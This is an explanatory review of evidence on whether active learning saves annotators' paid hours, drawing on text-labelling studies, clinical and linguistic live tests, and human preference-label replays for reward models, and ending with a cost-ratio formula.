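### Disagreement as information about values

Every calculation with e counts a minority vote as an error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* rejects that premise, arguing that variation from real ambiguity and subjectivity "cannot and should not be eliminated", and that a single consensus label erases the range of values in the data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues show this effect in their reward models, which predicted winners about as decisively on contested pairs as on pairs with high agreement. A language model trained on such rewards learns to satisfy one side.

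If the goal is to learn what share of people prefer each response, labels on an evenly split pair have some value. But estimating the share to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 votes when opinion is evenly divided and 61 when it is split 80 to 20. Few projects could collect that many votes for every pair, so they would have to pool votes across similar pairs and similar people. Liu and colleagues list several possible targets: the average preference, a subgroup's, an individual's, or a compromise that works across groups. A project has to choose one before it can tell which labels are informative.

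Ghafouri's team also objects to treating every disagreement between annotators as a difference in values. An annotator who scores the same greeting 10 and then 100 reveals nothing about their values, and a model that represents both scores as legitimate opinions is fitting noise. Having the same annotators repeat a few comparisons helps distinguish this noise from differences in values, as long as enough time passes for them to forget their first answers.

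Whichever target a project chooses, it should store each vote with an anonymous annotator code. *Diverging Preferences* was possible only because the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 teams had kept the individual votes they left out of their public releases.

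## What happened when studies counted annotators' hours

The best evidence on whether active selection saves paid hours comes from text labelling, not from preference comparisons. Between 2008 and 2019, several teams measured how long people took to mark names in news reports, medical terms in clinical notes or word parts in a Mayan language. When the selection rule ignored annotation time, it usually saved a smaller share of hours than of labels, and sometimes it saved no hours. The most encouraging result with live annotators, a 20.5% to 30.2% cut in annotation time, came from a rule that took into account how long each sentence was predicted to take.

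The extra reading time also applies to preference labelling, since a rule that favours long sentences may also favour long responses. Extra marking is less of a problem, because annotators make only one choice per pair of responses, however much the responses contain, whereas a sentence with four names needs four marks. That extra work returns if a project also asks annotators to highlight passages or write reasons.

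Some of the evidence comes from replays of recorded times and some from live studies, in which people label items as the algorithm chooses them. A replay can repeat the same comparison dozens of times, so chance affects the result less. But the recorded time for a sentence never changes, while a real annotator's time depends on what they have already seen. Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How well does active learning actually work?*, point out that an informative example probably takes longer to label early in a project than after much practice. Active selection chooses such examples early, so a replay may understate k.

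### Replays with recorded times

Settles, Craven and Friedland (2008), in *Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs*, collected annotation times on four datasets. They tested active selection on three text tasks: labelling entities and the relations between them, judging whether text is speculative, and extracting information. Selecting items by entropy reduced the number of items to label, but it saved time in only one task, where every item took about the same time to label. In the other two, the chosen items must have taken long enough to cancel the saving.

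A project can find out which of these cases it resembles by timing annotators on just 100 random items. If the slowest item takes only 20% longer than the average, a selection rule is unlikely to raise k much above 1.2. If some items take ten times as long as others, k could fall anywhere in a wide range.

In the replay described earlier, Tomanek and Hahn found that a rule with no information about cost saved 46% of the words but only 33% of the time. *A Comparison of Models for Cost-Sensitive Active Learning* (Tomanek and Hahn, 2010) used the same timed news reports to test rules that took cost into account. To reach an F-score of 85%, random selection took more than 6,060 seconds of annotation. A rule that weighed each sentence's informativeness against its recorded annotation time took 3,410 seconds, a saving of 44%. A further version required human labels only for the words whose predicted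 labels were uncertain and used the model's labels for the rest of the sentence. It took 2,806 seconds, a saving of 54%.

The 54% is close to a best case. The rule used the actual time for each sentence, which people in a live project know only after someone has annotated it. An annotator who is asked about two words may also have to read the whole sentence to understand them, and a replay that adds up the times for those two words could leave out some of that reading time.

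The selection rules that accounted for annotation time also lost their advantage over those that ignored it after the first 2,500 to 4,000 seconds, depending on how the team measured informativeness. Tomanek and Hahn attribute this to the size of the pool, which soon ran out of items that were both informative and quick to label, and they expect better results with larger pools. Preference projects can have large pools because a language model can generate as many candidate pairs as the selection rule can score.

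### The same labels counted in words, corrections and hours

The largest saving in hours comes from a study that estimated the hours with a formula. In Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, the task was to correct a computer's part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on) in articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. The team had timed people doing this work in an earlier user study and fitted a formula to the results:

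seconds per sentence = 12.57 + 3.795 × words + 5.387 × corrections

A 25-word sentence with two wrong tags would take 118 seconds. The words account for 95 of them and the corrections for only 11.

By this formula, the best rule reached 96.5% tagging accuracy in 77% fewer hours than random selection. It scored each sentence by the model's estimate of the chance that its tags contained an error, divided by the sentence's length. Random selection was the fastest method at low target accuracies, and all the active rules saved substantial time only above 92%.

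The formula explains only about 18% of the variation in how long people took, so it is a weak basis for a figure as large as 77%. If the rule tends to pick sentences that are slow to annotate for reasons other than length and corrections, such as unusual grammar, the true saving is lower.

Haertel and colleagues also show how much the choice of unit matters. Choosing the longest sentences worked rather well when they counted sentences, but was worse than choosing at random when they counted words. When they counted corrected tags, random selection did slightly better than every active rule they compared, because those rules favoured sentences with many wrong tags.

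*Active Learning with a Human In The Loop* (Clancy, Bayer and Kozierok, 2012) reported a similar result with corrections but drew a much more negative conclusion. The team worked at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and had to decide whether to build active selection into MITRE's annotation software. Eight colleagues spent 35 minutes correcting automatic name tags in whole documents and another 35 minutes correcting them in separate segments. The number of edits predicted a person's time better than the number of words, so the team measured effort in edits and re-ran its simulations of active selection.

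Active selection had a clear advantage when annotation effort was measured in sentences, but a much smaller one when it was measured in words. When effort was measured in edits, picking the sentences the model was least confident about was worse than picking at random, and a rule based on the margin between the two most likely labellings was no better than random. MITRE's team left active selection out of the software.

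None of the eight people worked on actively chosen sentences, so this does not measure hours. Counting edits also treats a sentence with no errors as taking no time, although somebody has to read it to find that out. Random selection picks more such sentences, so the measure favours it. The MITRE result and the 77% saving are therefore compatible. Haertel's team found no gain in corrections either, and the saving appeared only when the team's formula added reading time.

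The timed sessions also showed that counting text instead of time can mislead. For one annotator whose results the report plots both ways, working on separate segments looked more efficient per word than working through documents, but the advantage disappeared when measured per minute. Across all eight people, working through documents was slightly better, though Clancy and colleagues caution against reading much into the difference.

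### Two nurses, four hours each

*An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition* (Chen, Lask and colleagues, 2017) reports both a simulation and a live test of a selection rule called CAUSE. The task was to mark medical problems, treatments and tests in clinical notes. CAUSE groups sentences on similar topics, ranks the groups by average uncertainty, and takes the most uncertain sentence from each of the top groups, so that one batch doesn't contain five versions of the same prescription.

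The simulation assumed that every word took the same time to annotate. The team compared the models after about 7,200 words, to match two hours of work at one word per second. The model trained on CAUSE's sentences had an F-score of 0.713, compared with 0.696 for random selection and 0.697 for plain uncertainty sampling.

Two nurses then did the actual annotation. After training and practice, each completed four half-hour sessions with random selection and, a week later, four with CAUSE. The software retrained its model in the background, so the nurses never had to wait for the next sentence.

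| | Nurse 1, random | Nurse 1, active | Nurse 2, random | Nurse 2, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled | 655 | 232 | 651 | 240 |
| Words per sentence | 12.2 | 27.0 | 11.3 | 27.0 |
| Words per minute | 67.7 | 53.3 | 62.4 | 54.3 |
| Medical terms marked per minute | 7.88 | 7.72 | 7.35 | 7.90 |
| F-score after two hours | 0.680 | 0.666 | 0.682 | 0.691 |

Active selection produced a slightly worse model for one nurse and a slightly better one for the other. Counting only sentences would have shown a label saving of about 64%, since each nurse reached nearly the same quality with just over a third as many sentences. But a chosen sentence took about 30 seconds to annotate, compared with 11 for a random one. The time ratio k was 2.8 for both nurses, about the same as the factor by which active selection reduced the number of sentences, so the extra time per sentence cancelled the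 saving.

Most of that slowdown came from length. For the first nurse, chosen sentences had 2.2 times as many words and each word took 1.27 times as long, so each sentence took about 2.8 times as long. The extra time per word probably went to marking more medical terms, because both nurses marked seven to eight terms a minute under either method. Varadarajan and colleagues used tweets, which are all short, and no selection rule slowed their annotators by more than 13%.

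The simulation's assumption about words was off by 15% for one nurse and 27% for the other. That error was large enough to hide the problem because the simulated advantage was only 0.017 in F-score. Chen and colleagues conclude that the time needed to annotate the chosen sentences "strongly offset" their extra information.

The main weakness of the live test is that random selection always came first, so any benefit from practice went to active selection. The second nurse, whose model improved under active selection, marked 7% more terms per minute in the second week, and practice may explain the model's gain. The first nurse marked 2% fewer, and that nurse's model got worse, which practice can't explain but an off day could. With two people and one run of each method per person, the F-score differences of 0.014 and 0.009 could also be due to chance. The near-tripling of time per sentence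 is much firmer evidence, because it appeared for both nurses and is far too large to be an effect of order.

### An expert and a newcomer

Baldridge and Palmer kept the order of conditions from skewing their comparison. Two experienced field linguists labelled word parts in Uspanteko, a Mayan language, choosing from 69 possible labels. One spoke a closely related language and had worked extensively on Uspanteko, while the other was new to it and used a dictionary. Each worked under six conditions that combined three ways of choosing clauses (in order, at random or by uncertainty) with showing or hiding the model's suggested labels. Every round of 60 clauses contained ten from each condition, so practice affected all six about equally.

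The researchers recorded the time for every clause and compared the resulting models over the first 12,500 seconds, or about three and a half hours, of work in each condition. The table shows how much less error, on average over that period, the models had with uncertainty selection than with random selection:

| | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5.8% less | 4.5% less |
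| Newcomer | 6.6% less | 9.1% more |

Uncertainty selection therefore helped the newcomer about as much as the expert when the model's suggestions weren't shown. When they were shown, the newcomer did worse with uncertainty selection than with random selection and no suggestions. Uncertainty selection picks the clauses where the model is least sure and its suggestions are most likely to be wrong, and an annotator who doesn't know the language has little basis for rejecting them.

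This matters for preference projects that show annotators an AI system's verdict or summary to speed up difficult comparisons. If the same model chooses the comparisons, annotators see its advice mostly on the comparisons where it is least reliable. Crowd workers outside their field may follow bad advice that specialists might ignore.

The study also provides stronger evidence than the test with astrophysics students that annotators disagree more on items chosen by active selection. When the model's suggestions were hidden, the two linguists gave the same label to 84% of word parts in randomly selected clauses but only 62% in clauses selected by uncertainty. With suggestions shown, the figures were 76% and 60%. The random figures come from only about 40 clauses each, because random selection rarely gave both people the same clause, while the uncertainty figures come from about 300. But the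 gaps are large, and both annotators also matched the collection's original labels less often on uncertain clauses. Without suggestions, the expert's match rate was 70% on random clauses and 61% on uncertain ones, and the newcomer's was 74% and 60%.

Despite these noisier labels, uncertainty selection still beat random selection in three of the four comparisons, though the gains were modest and each came from one person. Because the study used human labels and measured time, these gains already account for both k and the loss of label quality.

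Once the researchers counted time, the expert with uncertain clauses was clearly ahead of the newcomer with random clauses and suggestions. The expert averaged 4.1 seconds per word part and the newcomer 8.0. When the researchers compared results per word part, the newcomer had seemed to do better. If the expert's hourly rate had been twice as high, much of the expert's advantage would have disappeared.

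### Adding predicted time to the rule

After the test with the nurses, several of the same researchers built a rule that chose sentences based on both how informative they were and how long they would take to annotate. The rule, described in Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), *Cost-aware active learning for named entity recognition in clinical text*, estimated annotation time from each sentence's words and grammar. In a live comparison, it cut annotation time by 20.5% to 30.2% relative to random selection.

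An earlier version of this work appears in Chen's 2015 doctoral dissertation, *Active Learning for Named Entity Recognition in Clinical Text*. There too, a rule that ignored cost did not reliably beat random selection with real users. According to the dissertation's summary, the cost-aware rule saved about 33.3% in simulation and up to about 26.5% of real annotation time for one user.

These results don't show how much of the saving came from the cost estimate, because the live test compared the rule with random selection, not with the same rule without the estimate. The cost-blind version failed with the nurses, which suggests that the estimate mattered. Wei and colleagues also report that accuracy, tiredness and people's physical and mental condition noticeably affected the results, so another team should expect a different figure.

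The next table compares the studies. A dash means that the main comparison was in time, with no matching saving in labels.

| Study | Saving in labels | Saving in hours | People timed | Did the rule take cost into account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles and colleagues, two tasks | Yes | None | Several | No |
| Settles and colleagues, third task | Yes | Yes | Several | No |
| Tomanek and Hahn, first replay | 46% of words | 33% | 1 | No |
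| Tomanek and Hahn, second replay | – | 44% to 54% | 2 | Yes, recorded times |
| Haertel and colleagues (2008) | – | 77%, by formula | Many, in an earlier study | Partly, through sentence length |
| Clancy and colleagues | Yes | None, counted in edits | 8 | No |
| Chen and colleagues, live | About 64% of sentences | A loss for one nurse, a small gain for the other | 2 | No |
| Baldridge and Palmer, live | – | A gain in three comparisons of four | 2 | No |
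| Wei and colleagues, live | – | 20.5% to 30.2% | Several | Yes, predicted times |

All the savings above a third come from studies in which no one labelled sentences live, as an algorithm selected them. Studies with live labelling are a safer guide for setting a budget, and their results range from a small loss to a saving of about 30%.

### How dividing by time works, and how it fails

The usual cost-aware rule divides an item's informativeness by the time it should take, then picks the item with the highest result:

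score = predicted benefit / predicted time

Suppose a long pair of responses offers 0.6 bits of information and takes 300 seconds to judge, while a short pair offers 0.2 bits and takes 60 seconds. An hour of long pairs yields 12 × 0.6 = 7.2 bits and an hour of short pairs yields 60 × 0.2 = 12 bits, so the rule of dividing information by judging time picks the short pair. Unlike the time penalty that Bıyık's team proposed, this rule doesn't require deciding how many bits a second is worth.

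The arithmetic is sensitive to errors. If the short pairs offered only 0.1 bits each, an hour of them would yield 6 bits, and the long pairs would be the better choice. The long pairs could also be better if each short pair was informative on its own but overlapped with the others, so that the model learned much less from the fiftieth than from the first.

Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2015), in *An Analytic and Empirical Evaluation of Return-on-Investment-Based Active Learning*, worked out when the rule gives the best possible results across a whole project. They proved that it does so under four conditions:

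1. Benefit and cost are uncorrelated.
2. The benefit and cost of an item don't depend on what people have already labelled.
3. Each label is independent of the others, given the item and the existing data.
4. The estimates of benefit and cost are proportional to the true values.

The second condition clearly fails in practice, since similar items make each other redundant. The fourth condition explains several of the disappointing results. A selection rule that ignores annotation time only has to rank items correctly. Once the rule divides scores by time, an item with twice the score has to be twice as useful.

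A common measure of informativeness breaks this condition. Least confidence is 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gives to its best guess. Take a long sentence with P = 0.001 and an expected time of 100 seconds, and a short one with P = 0.5 and an expected time of 20 seconds:

| Measure of benefit | Long sentence, per second | Short sentence, per second | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − P | 0.999 / 100 = 0.010 | 0.5 / 20 = 0.025 | Short |
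| −ln P | 6.91 / 100 = 0.069 | 0.69 / 20 = 0.035 | Long |

Both measures rank the long sentence as more informative before the division. But 1 − P can never exceed 1, so very uncertain sentences all get nearly the same score, and time determines their order after the division. When Tomanek and Hahn divided least confidence by recorded time in their replay, the rule did worse than random selection, even though it used the exact times. After they rescaled the measure with an exponential function, the same rule did better than the version that ignored time.

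Haertel's team tested the idea further with 20 simulated annotators, each working for 50 hours on part-of-speech tags. When selection used the true annotation times, even treating every sentence as equally informative beat random selection. With predicted times, −ln P still beat random selection, but least confidence did no better than random, and treating every sentence as equally informative did much worse. That last rule picks the sentences predicted to be quickest, which were nearly always the shortest and contained disproportionately little information.

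Annotation time is hard to predict. MITRE's team predicted people's times with a correlation of 0.75, which accounts for 56% of the variation, but it used information such as the number of edits, which is available only after the work is finished. Segments that were slow for one person were often not slow for another. According to Clancy and colleagues, Settles's team reached a correlation of 0.85 on one task from information available in advance. Even so, on sequence labelling, its rule beat random selection only when it used the true times, and did worse when it used predicted ones.

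The predictions do the most damage on short items. Haertel's team fitted a formula of the same form to the same user study in both papers. For a 30-word sentence with two corrections, the two versions predict nearly the same time, 137 and 139 seconds. For a five-word sentence with no corrections, the 2008 version predicts 32 seconds and the 2015 version predicts 64. Switching from the later formula to the earlier one would double the short sentence's score and hardly change the long sentence's.

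Annotation time may have been easier to predict in the clinical task. Averaged over two hours, the nurses needed 7.6 to 8.2 seconds per medical term, whichever method chose the sentences. A model that could estimate how many terms a sentence contained could therefore have estimated its annotation time fairly well. Preference comparisons have no such countable unit of work, and length predicted time poorly in the film reviews that Arora's team used.

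One response is to make the rule less sensitive to length. In *CAL-Log*, Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya (2026) divide entropy by a predicted annotation time that grows with the logarithm of length, so the predicted time for a 500-word document is only about 1.6 times that for a 50-word one. They reason that skilled readers skim. In their simulation, however, annotation took 0.24 seconds per word plus 3 seconds per document, so the longer document would take about eight times as long.

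On the six datasets where the models reached an F-score of 0.80, reaching it took an average of 148.5 simulated minutes with plain entropy, 93.7 with random selection, and 38.3 with the logarithmic rule. Dividing by an annotation time proportional to length reduced the average to 32.3 minutes but did slightly less well over the full two hours. The logarithmic rule underestimates the annotation time of long documents, which may have helped by keeping some of them in the training data.

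The exact speed-ups deserve little weight because, for most of the other methods, the reported average score falls by about half between 30 and 60 minutes of annotation, which extra labels should not cause. The project also included a live evaluation with 42 people, but it tested whether the estimated reading speeds and on-screen explanations made sense to them, not how many hours were saved.

Avoiding slow items altogether can limit a model's performance. Before selection began, Tomanek and Hahn removed every sentence that took longer than a fixed limit to annotate. With a limit of 7.5 seconds, which excluded the slowest quarter of sentences, the model's F-score never rose above 84%. With a limit of 15 seconds, it reached 88%.

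A preference project that divides each pair's selection score by its reading time could hit the same ceiling. Its annotators would see mostly short responses, and a reward model trained on their labels might judge long answers badly. The project could limit that risk by sorting candidate pairs into length bands, fixing the number of labels for each band and applying the rule only within a band. This would reduce the time saved, because annotators would still have to read long pairs.

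## What happened with preference labels given by people

Few studies have compared active with random selection on human preference labels. Two of them replayed stored labels from simulated movement tasks and found no gain. One study of language models reports a gain. In a different task, ranking finished models, choosing comparisons in advance produced fewer ties.

### The first human labels, in 2017

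The earliest work on deep networks combined human labels with active selection. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs of video clips as they needed, had three reward models predict the winner of each pair, and sent contractors the pairs on which the predictions varied most. To check whether this selection helped, they compared it with training on random pairs, using only simulated labels from a judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. They used 700 labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Selection worsened performance on some tasks, but because the labels were simulated, this is not direct evidence about human labels.

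The team compared human labels with simulated ones, using active selection for both. On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated labels to equally efficient. On most Atari games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as 5,500 simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 simulated ones.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because contractors made mistakes, different contractors labelled the same run inconsistently, and contractors worked at an uneven pace, which could concentrate the labels on a narrow range of situations. Simulated labels arrive on schedule, so the last problem arises only when labels are collected live from people.

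People also judged some things better than the simulated judge did. In one robotics task, the team had asked contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and the robot learned faster from their labels than from the simulated judge's. In the driving game *Enduro*, contractors rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, so the agent could learn from their labels before it was able to pass one. But in *Q\*bert*, the agent trained on human labels never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

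Each human result came from a single run, while the simulated results were averages of three or five runs, so a difference on any one task could be due to chance. Even a real difference would not necessarily lower the saving factor s. If a human label is 60% as useful as a simulated one under both random and active selection, both methods need more labels and s stays the same. s falls only if using human labels makes actively chosen pairs lose more of their usefulness than random pairs do.

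Using fewer labels would have saved little money. The team estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, so halving them would have saved $18. It estimated that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25.

### Replays with stored human labels

Zhou and Biyik ran the same kind of comparison with simulated labels and then with human ones. Their 12 tasks involved simulated walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. They trained a reward model on eight labelled pairs of movement clips, then added 60 more from a pool of 150,000. They sampled the simulated labels using the Bradley-Terry formula, and about 5% to 15% of these labels favoured the worse clip.

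The researchers scored each model by log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability it had given to the label that turned out to be correct, on 3,000 held-out pairs. The table shows how much this score, averaged over the whole run, changed when mutual information chose the pairs:

| How the model estimated its uncertainty | Change with active selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | < 0.001 |
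| Laplace (a bell curve around the trained weights) | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's weights | +0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Zhou and Biyik's subspace method | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Three of the five methods scored clearly higher with chosen pairs than with random pairs. The ensemble gained the most from choosing pairs, but it still scored about 0.04 lower than the subspace method did with random pairs. A project using the ensemble could therefore have gained more by switching to a different model than by choosing pairs.

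Zhou and Biyik then repeated the test with labels from crowd workers. None of the five methods did better with active selection than with random selection, and none predicted the held-out labels well. They report this result in a graph averaged over the tasks and don't name the selection rule, although the main experiments used mutual information. The choice of rule matters because rules based on variance or entropy had failed to help the two best-scoring methods even with simulated labels. The variance rule did especially badly for the subspace method on two tasks, twirling a pen and crossing a large maze.

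This replay study gives evidence about s, but it reports no annotation times, so it can't show whether the chosen pairs were slower to judge.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected the labels for *Uni-RLHF* by paying about 100 people with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. They gave annotators written standards and five worked examples, and discarded labels from those who did badly on a small set of pairs that experts had judged. On one driving task, these measures raised agreement with the experts to 98%. The paper's overview of the data lists no tasks from the family of mazes that Zhou and Biyik used, so the source of the labels for those tasks is unclear.

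*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports a smaller replay that didn't mix annotators. Six people each compared 100 random pairs of clips to teach an agent where the goal lay in a maze. The researchers trained on 15 labels from each person, chosen either at random or by one of four active rules. They couldn't choose pairs live because their ensemble took too long to update between questions.

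Ensemble disagreement did best of the four active rules, but random selection beat it for four of the six people, by roughly two points on average. With six people, a gap that small could easily be chance. Both scored around 118 to 120, against 134.6 for an agent trained on the true reward. The two rules that relied on dropout did worse, averaging 10 and 14 points below random selection. When the researchers pooled all 600 labels and again chose 15, random selection scored 122.5 and ensemble disagreement 122.6.

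The researchers blame the small pools, since a rule that picks 15 pairs from 100 has few good ones to find. With a much larger pool and simulated labels, selection by disagreement had scored 86.4 on this maze and random selection 71.6, on a scale where the true reward gives 100. But when they used an average that gives extreme runs less weight, the scores were 91.4 and 90.6, so selection by disagreement may have had little advantage even with the larger pool.

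Results with language models are more encouraging. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) reports improvements of more than 13% over baseline methods when labels are limited. The researchers trained three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on four datasets, including Anthropic's collection of human preferences. One version of their method selects from existing preference data, which makes it a replay. The 13% is a gain in performance for a fixed number of labels, so it isn't a value of s.

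### What could have removed the gain

Zhou and Biyik think their result probably reflects differences between annotators. Each of their methods fits a single set of preferences, while crowd labels may mix several. This explanation can't be ruled out, but the maze study found no gain even within one person's labels. The crowd workers also had written standards for each task, which leaves less room for differences in taste than choosing between two chatbot answers does.

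Noisy labels are another possible explanation, because they limit how well even a perfect model can score and so make any advantage harder to see. If 10% of the held-out labels are wrong, a perfect model beats a coin toss by 0.37 on Zhou and Biyik's measure. If 25% are wrong, the margin falls to 0.13, which leaves about a third as much room for a gain from selection to show.

It is uncertain how noisy the crowd labels were, because the 98% agreement comes from one driving task that was not among Zhou and Biyik's 12. Yuan and colleagues also trained agents on crowd labels and on simulated ones. On the walking tasks, with a simple reward model, the average scores were almost equal under one learning algorithm (73.3 and 73.7) but far apart under another (51.9 and 74.8). In each of five Atari games, agents trained on 2,000 crowd labels did at least as well as those trained on simulated labels.

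Those agents learned from many more labels than the 60 in the replay. By the information formula for noisy labels, 60 labels with 25% errors carry about as much information as 21 labels with 10% errors. A reward model may need more information than that before its uncertainty is useful for choosing what to label. In a simulated running task, the maze researchers found that selecting by disagreement helped most when the model started with 50 labels. It helped less with 25, which they thought too few to train a useful ensemble, and less with 100, which were enough to train a good model without selection.

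Three of the same five methods gained from selection when the labels were simulated, so poor uncertainty estimates can't be the whole explanation. But human labels may have made the estimates worse. Zhou and Biyik's reward models score each moment of a clip and add up the scores, as the simulated judge did, while people may judge the clip as a whole. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the total reward displayed above each one. In some kinds of comparison, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. A model that can't represent such judgements may stay uncertain about the same kinds of pairs, and selection may keep choosing them for labelling.

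No method predicted the crowd's choices well, whether the pairs were random or chosen. Choosing which pairs to label can't help much when a model learns little from any label. The most likely explanation therefore seems to be a small budget of less informative labels, perhaps combined with a reward model of the wrong form. If so, the result is weak evidence against active selection with thousands of human labels, but a good reason not to assume that a saving measured on simulated labels will carry over to human ones.

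Further replays could distinguish between the explanations. If active selection pulled ahead after 600 labels, the budget was too small, and if it did so on labels from a single annotator, differences between people were the problem. Adding errors to the simulated labels until they were as inconsistent as the crowd's would show how much noise alone reduces active selection's advantage. The human labels may not be the cause, since Oh and colleagues found no consistent gain with model judges.

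### Choosing comparisons to rank models

People also compare outputs to find out which of two finished models is better. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tried to reduce the number of comparisons needed by starting with the prompts least likely to produce a tie. Up to ten annotators judged each pair of models, on prompts that ranged from small talk to questions written to mislead.

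The rule needs only the probabilities that each model gave to the words of its own response. It compares the two lists by their KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

KL = Σ pA × log(pA / pB)

Here pA and pB are the probabilities at the same position in the two responses, rescaled so that each list adds up to 1. Prompts with the highest divergence come first. The team also tried a related measure, cross-entropy. The table shows how the number of ties in the first 20% of prompts compared with a random order:

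| Models compared | KL divergence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 11 and 3 billion parameters | 55% fewer | 51% fewer |
| Dolly, 12 and 7 billion parameters | 22% fewer | 7% fewer |
| Flan-T5 (11 billion) and Dolly (12 billion) | 1% more | 10% fewer |

Gains were smaller between families because people could usually tell those models apart anyway.

Boubdir's team counted a comparison as a tie if annotators called it one or if their votes were nearly balanced, so fewer ties mean less hesitation, less disagreement or both. For these rules and models, the chosen items were less contested than random ones, so a project that buys tie-break votes might have a vote ratio m below 1. The paper doesn't report how long the comparisons took.

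Cutting ties by 55% also reduces the number of labels needed by much less than 55%. If 40% of random comparisons end in ties, 100 comparisons give 60 clear results. With 55% fewer ties, they give 82, which is 1.4 times as many. If only 20% end in ties, the same cut raises the number of clear results from 80 to 91, which is 1.1 times as many.

This too was a replay. The annotators judged all the prompts, and the researchers then reordered the results and compared the prioritised orders with the average of 100 random ones. They rated the models with Elo, the chess system that updates players' scores after every game. In both comparisons within a family, the first 30% of results in random order put the wrong model ahead, while the prioritised orders had the right one ahead from early on. This means little for the Dolly models, because their final ratings were 1,403 and 1,397, which gives the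 higher-rated model a 50.8% chance of winning a comparison.

Clear-cut pairs are more useful for ranking because the goal is only to find which model people prefer overall, and a tie barely changes the result. In training, a model has to learn what people prefer across many kinds of response. If it already predicts the winner of a pair with 99% confidence, a label on that pair gives about a twenty-fifth as much information about the size of the reward gap as a label on an even pair.

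Pairs that people can judge easily but the model can't predict are also suitable for training. A ranking by KL divergence may include some of these pairs, since it identifies responses that differ without predicting which one people will like.

Putting clear-cut prompts first can also distort a ranking. Suppose people prefer model A on 38 of 100 prompts and model B on 32, and call the other 30 ties. If B wins 12 of the 20 prompts on which the responses differ most and A wins 8, a team that stops after those 20 will wrongly pick B. Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge that their method may over-represent some kinds of prompt, and recommend it for deciding what to label first rather than what to leave out.

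### Live studies so far

A short search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no live study that compared active with random selection on new human preference labels and recorded how long people took to give them. A comparable timed test exists for clinical notes, with two nurses as the annotators.

*ActiveDPO* (2025) trained a reward model on people's earlier preferences and used it to label the new responses that the language model wrote during training, explicitly to avoid paying for human annotation at every round.

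There are live studies in robotics, where a few questions are enough to teach a simple preference. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants answered ten questions for each of two tasks, and the algorithm updated its estimate after every answer. Its four conditions varied the algorithm's starting assumptions and whether participants got an explanation first, so the study tested those features rather than active selection. Participants in *CRED* (2026) answered six questions per task under three conditions. Both studies asked people to rate their workload on a standard questionnaire. These ratings can show that some questions are more tiring, but they can't be converted into paid hours.

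The closest recent work with real timings concerns classification. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed crowd workers on three kinds of question about whether words are positive or negative. They then used simulated annotators, built from crowd data, to count how many answers a model needed to reach 75% accuracy. An active rule chose the words in all three cases. Multiplying the two figures gives the total time:

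| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Pick the most positive or negative of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 |

Ranking needed 85% fewer answers than single labels but took only 42% less time. Picking one word needed more than twice as many answers as ranking, yet took slightly less time overall. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues chose questions by expected information per second, learning took over 57% less time than with active selection that asked only for single labels.

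## Running a pilot and working out the total cost

The saving factor s, the time ratio k, the vote ratio m and the extra fixed cost f combine into one figure, the cost under active selection divided by the cost under random selection:

cost ratio = (k × m) / s + f

Active selection saves money if the ratio is below 1. With random selection, labelling N items with v judgements each, at t minutes per judgement, takes N × v × t minutes. Active selection needs N/s items to reach the same model quality, with m × v judgements per item and k × t minutes per judgement. Dividing the second total by the first gives (k × m)/s, and f adds the cost of running the selection. The value of k must be measured per judgement, because m already counts the extra votes.

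The table works through three cases with k = 1.3, m = 1.25 and f = 0.05. These values are illustrative.

| Saving factor s | Labels saved | Cost ratio | Effect on the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.40 | 40% higher |
| 2 | 50% | 0.86 | 14% lower |
| 10 | 90% | 0.21 | 79% lower |

At these values, each chosen item costs 1.625 times as much to label as a random one. Active selection breaks even when s equals (k × m)/(1 − f), which is 1.71 here. A team can calculate this threshold before estimating s, then judge whether a saving that large is plausible.

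Most of a tenfold saving would remain even if annotators slowed down a lot. But the tenfold gain that Asghari and colleagues report can't be used as s in the formula, because it is measured against offline training.

The formula also assumes equal hourly pay and equal model quality. If the chosen items need specialists at $31 an hour and generalists at $20 could judge the random ones, the team has to multiply (k × m)/s by 1.55. Herde and colleagues define the aim of active learning as minimising the cost of annotation plus the cost of the trained model's mistakes. The formula can leave out the cost of mistakes only because s compares the two methods at the same quality. A team that stops labelling early and accepts a worse model can't count its smaller bill as a saving.

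### What goes into f

Computing may be a small part of f. The training runs by Oh and colleagues used 10,000 examples in batches of 64. If each selection cycle covers one batch, there are about 156 cycles, and the extra 172 seconds per cycle add up to 7.5 hours on one graphics processor. At an assumed $4 an hour, that costs $30.

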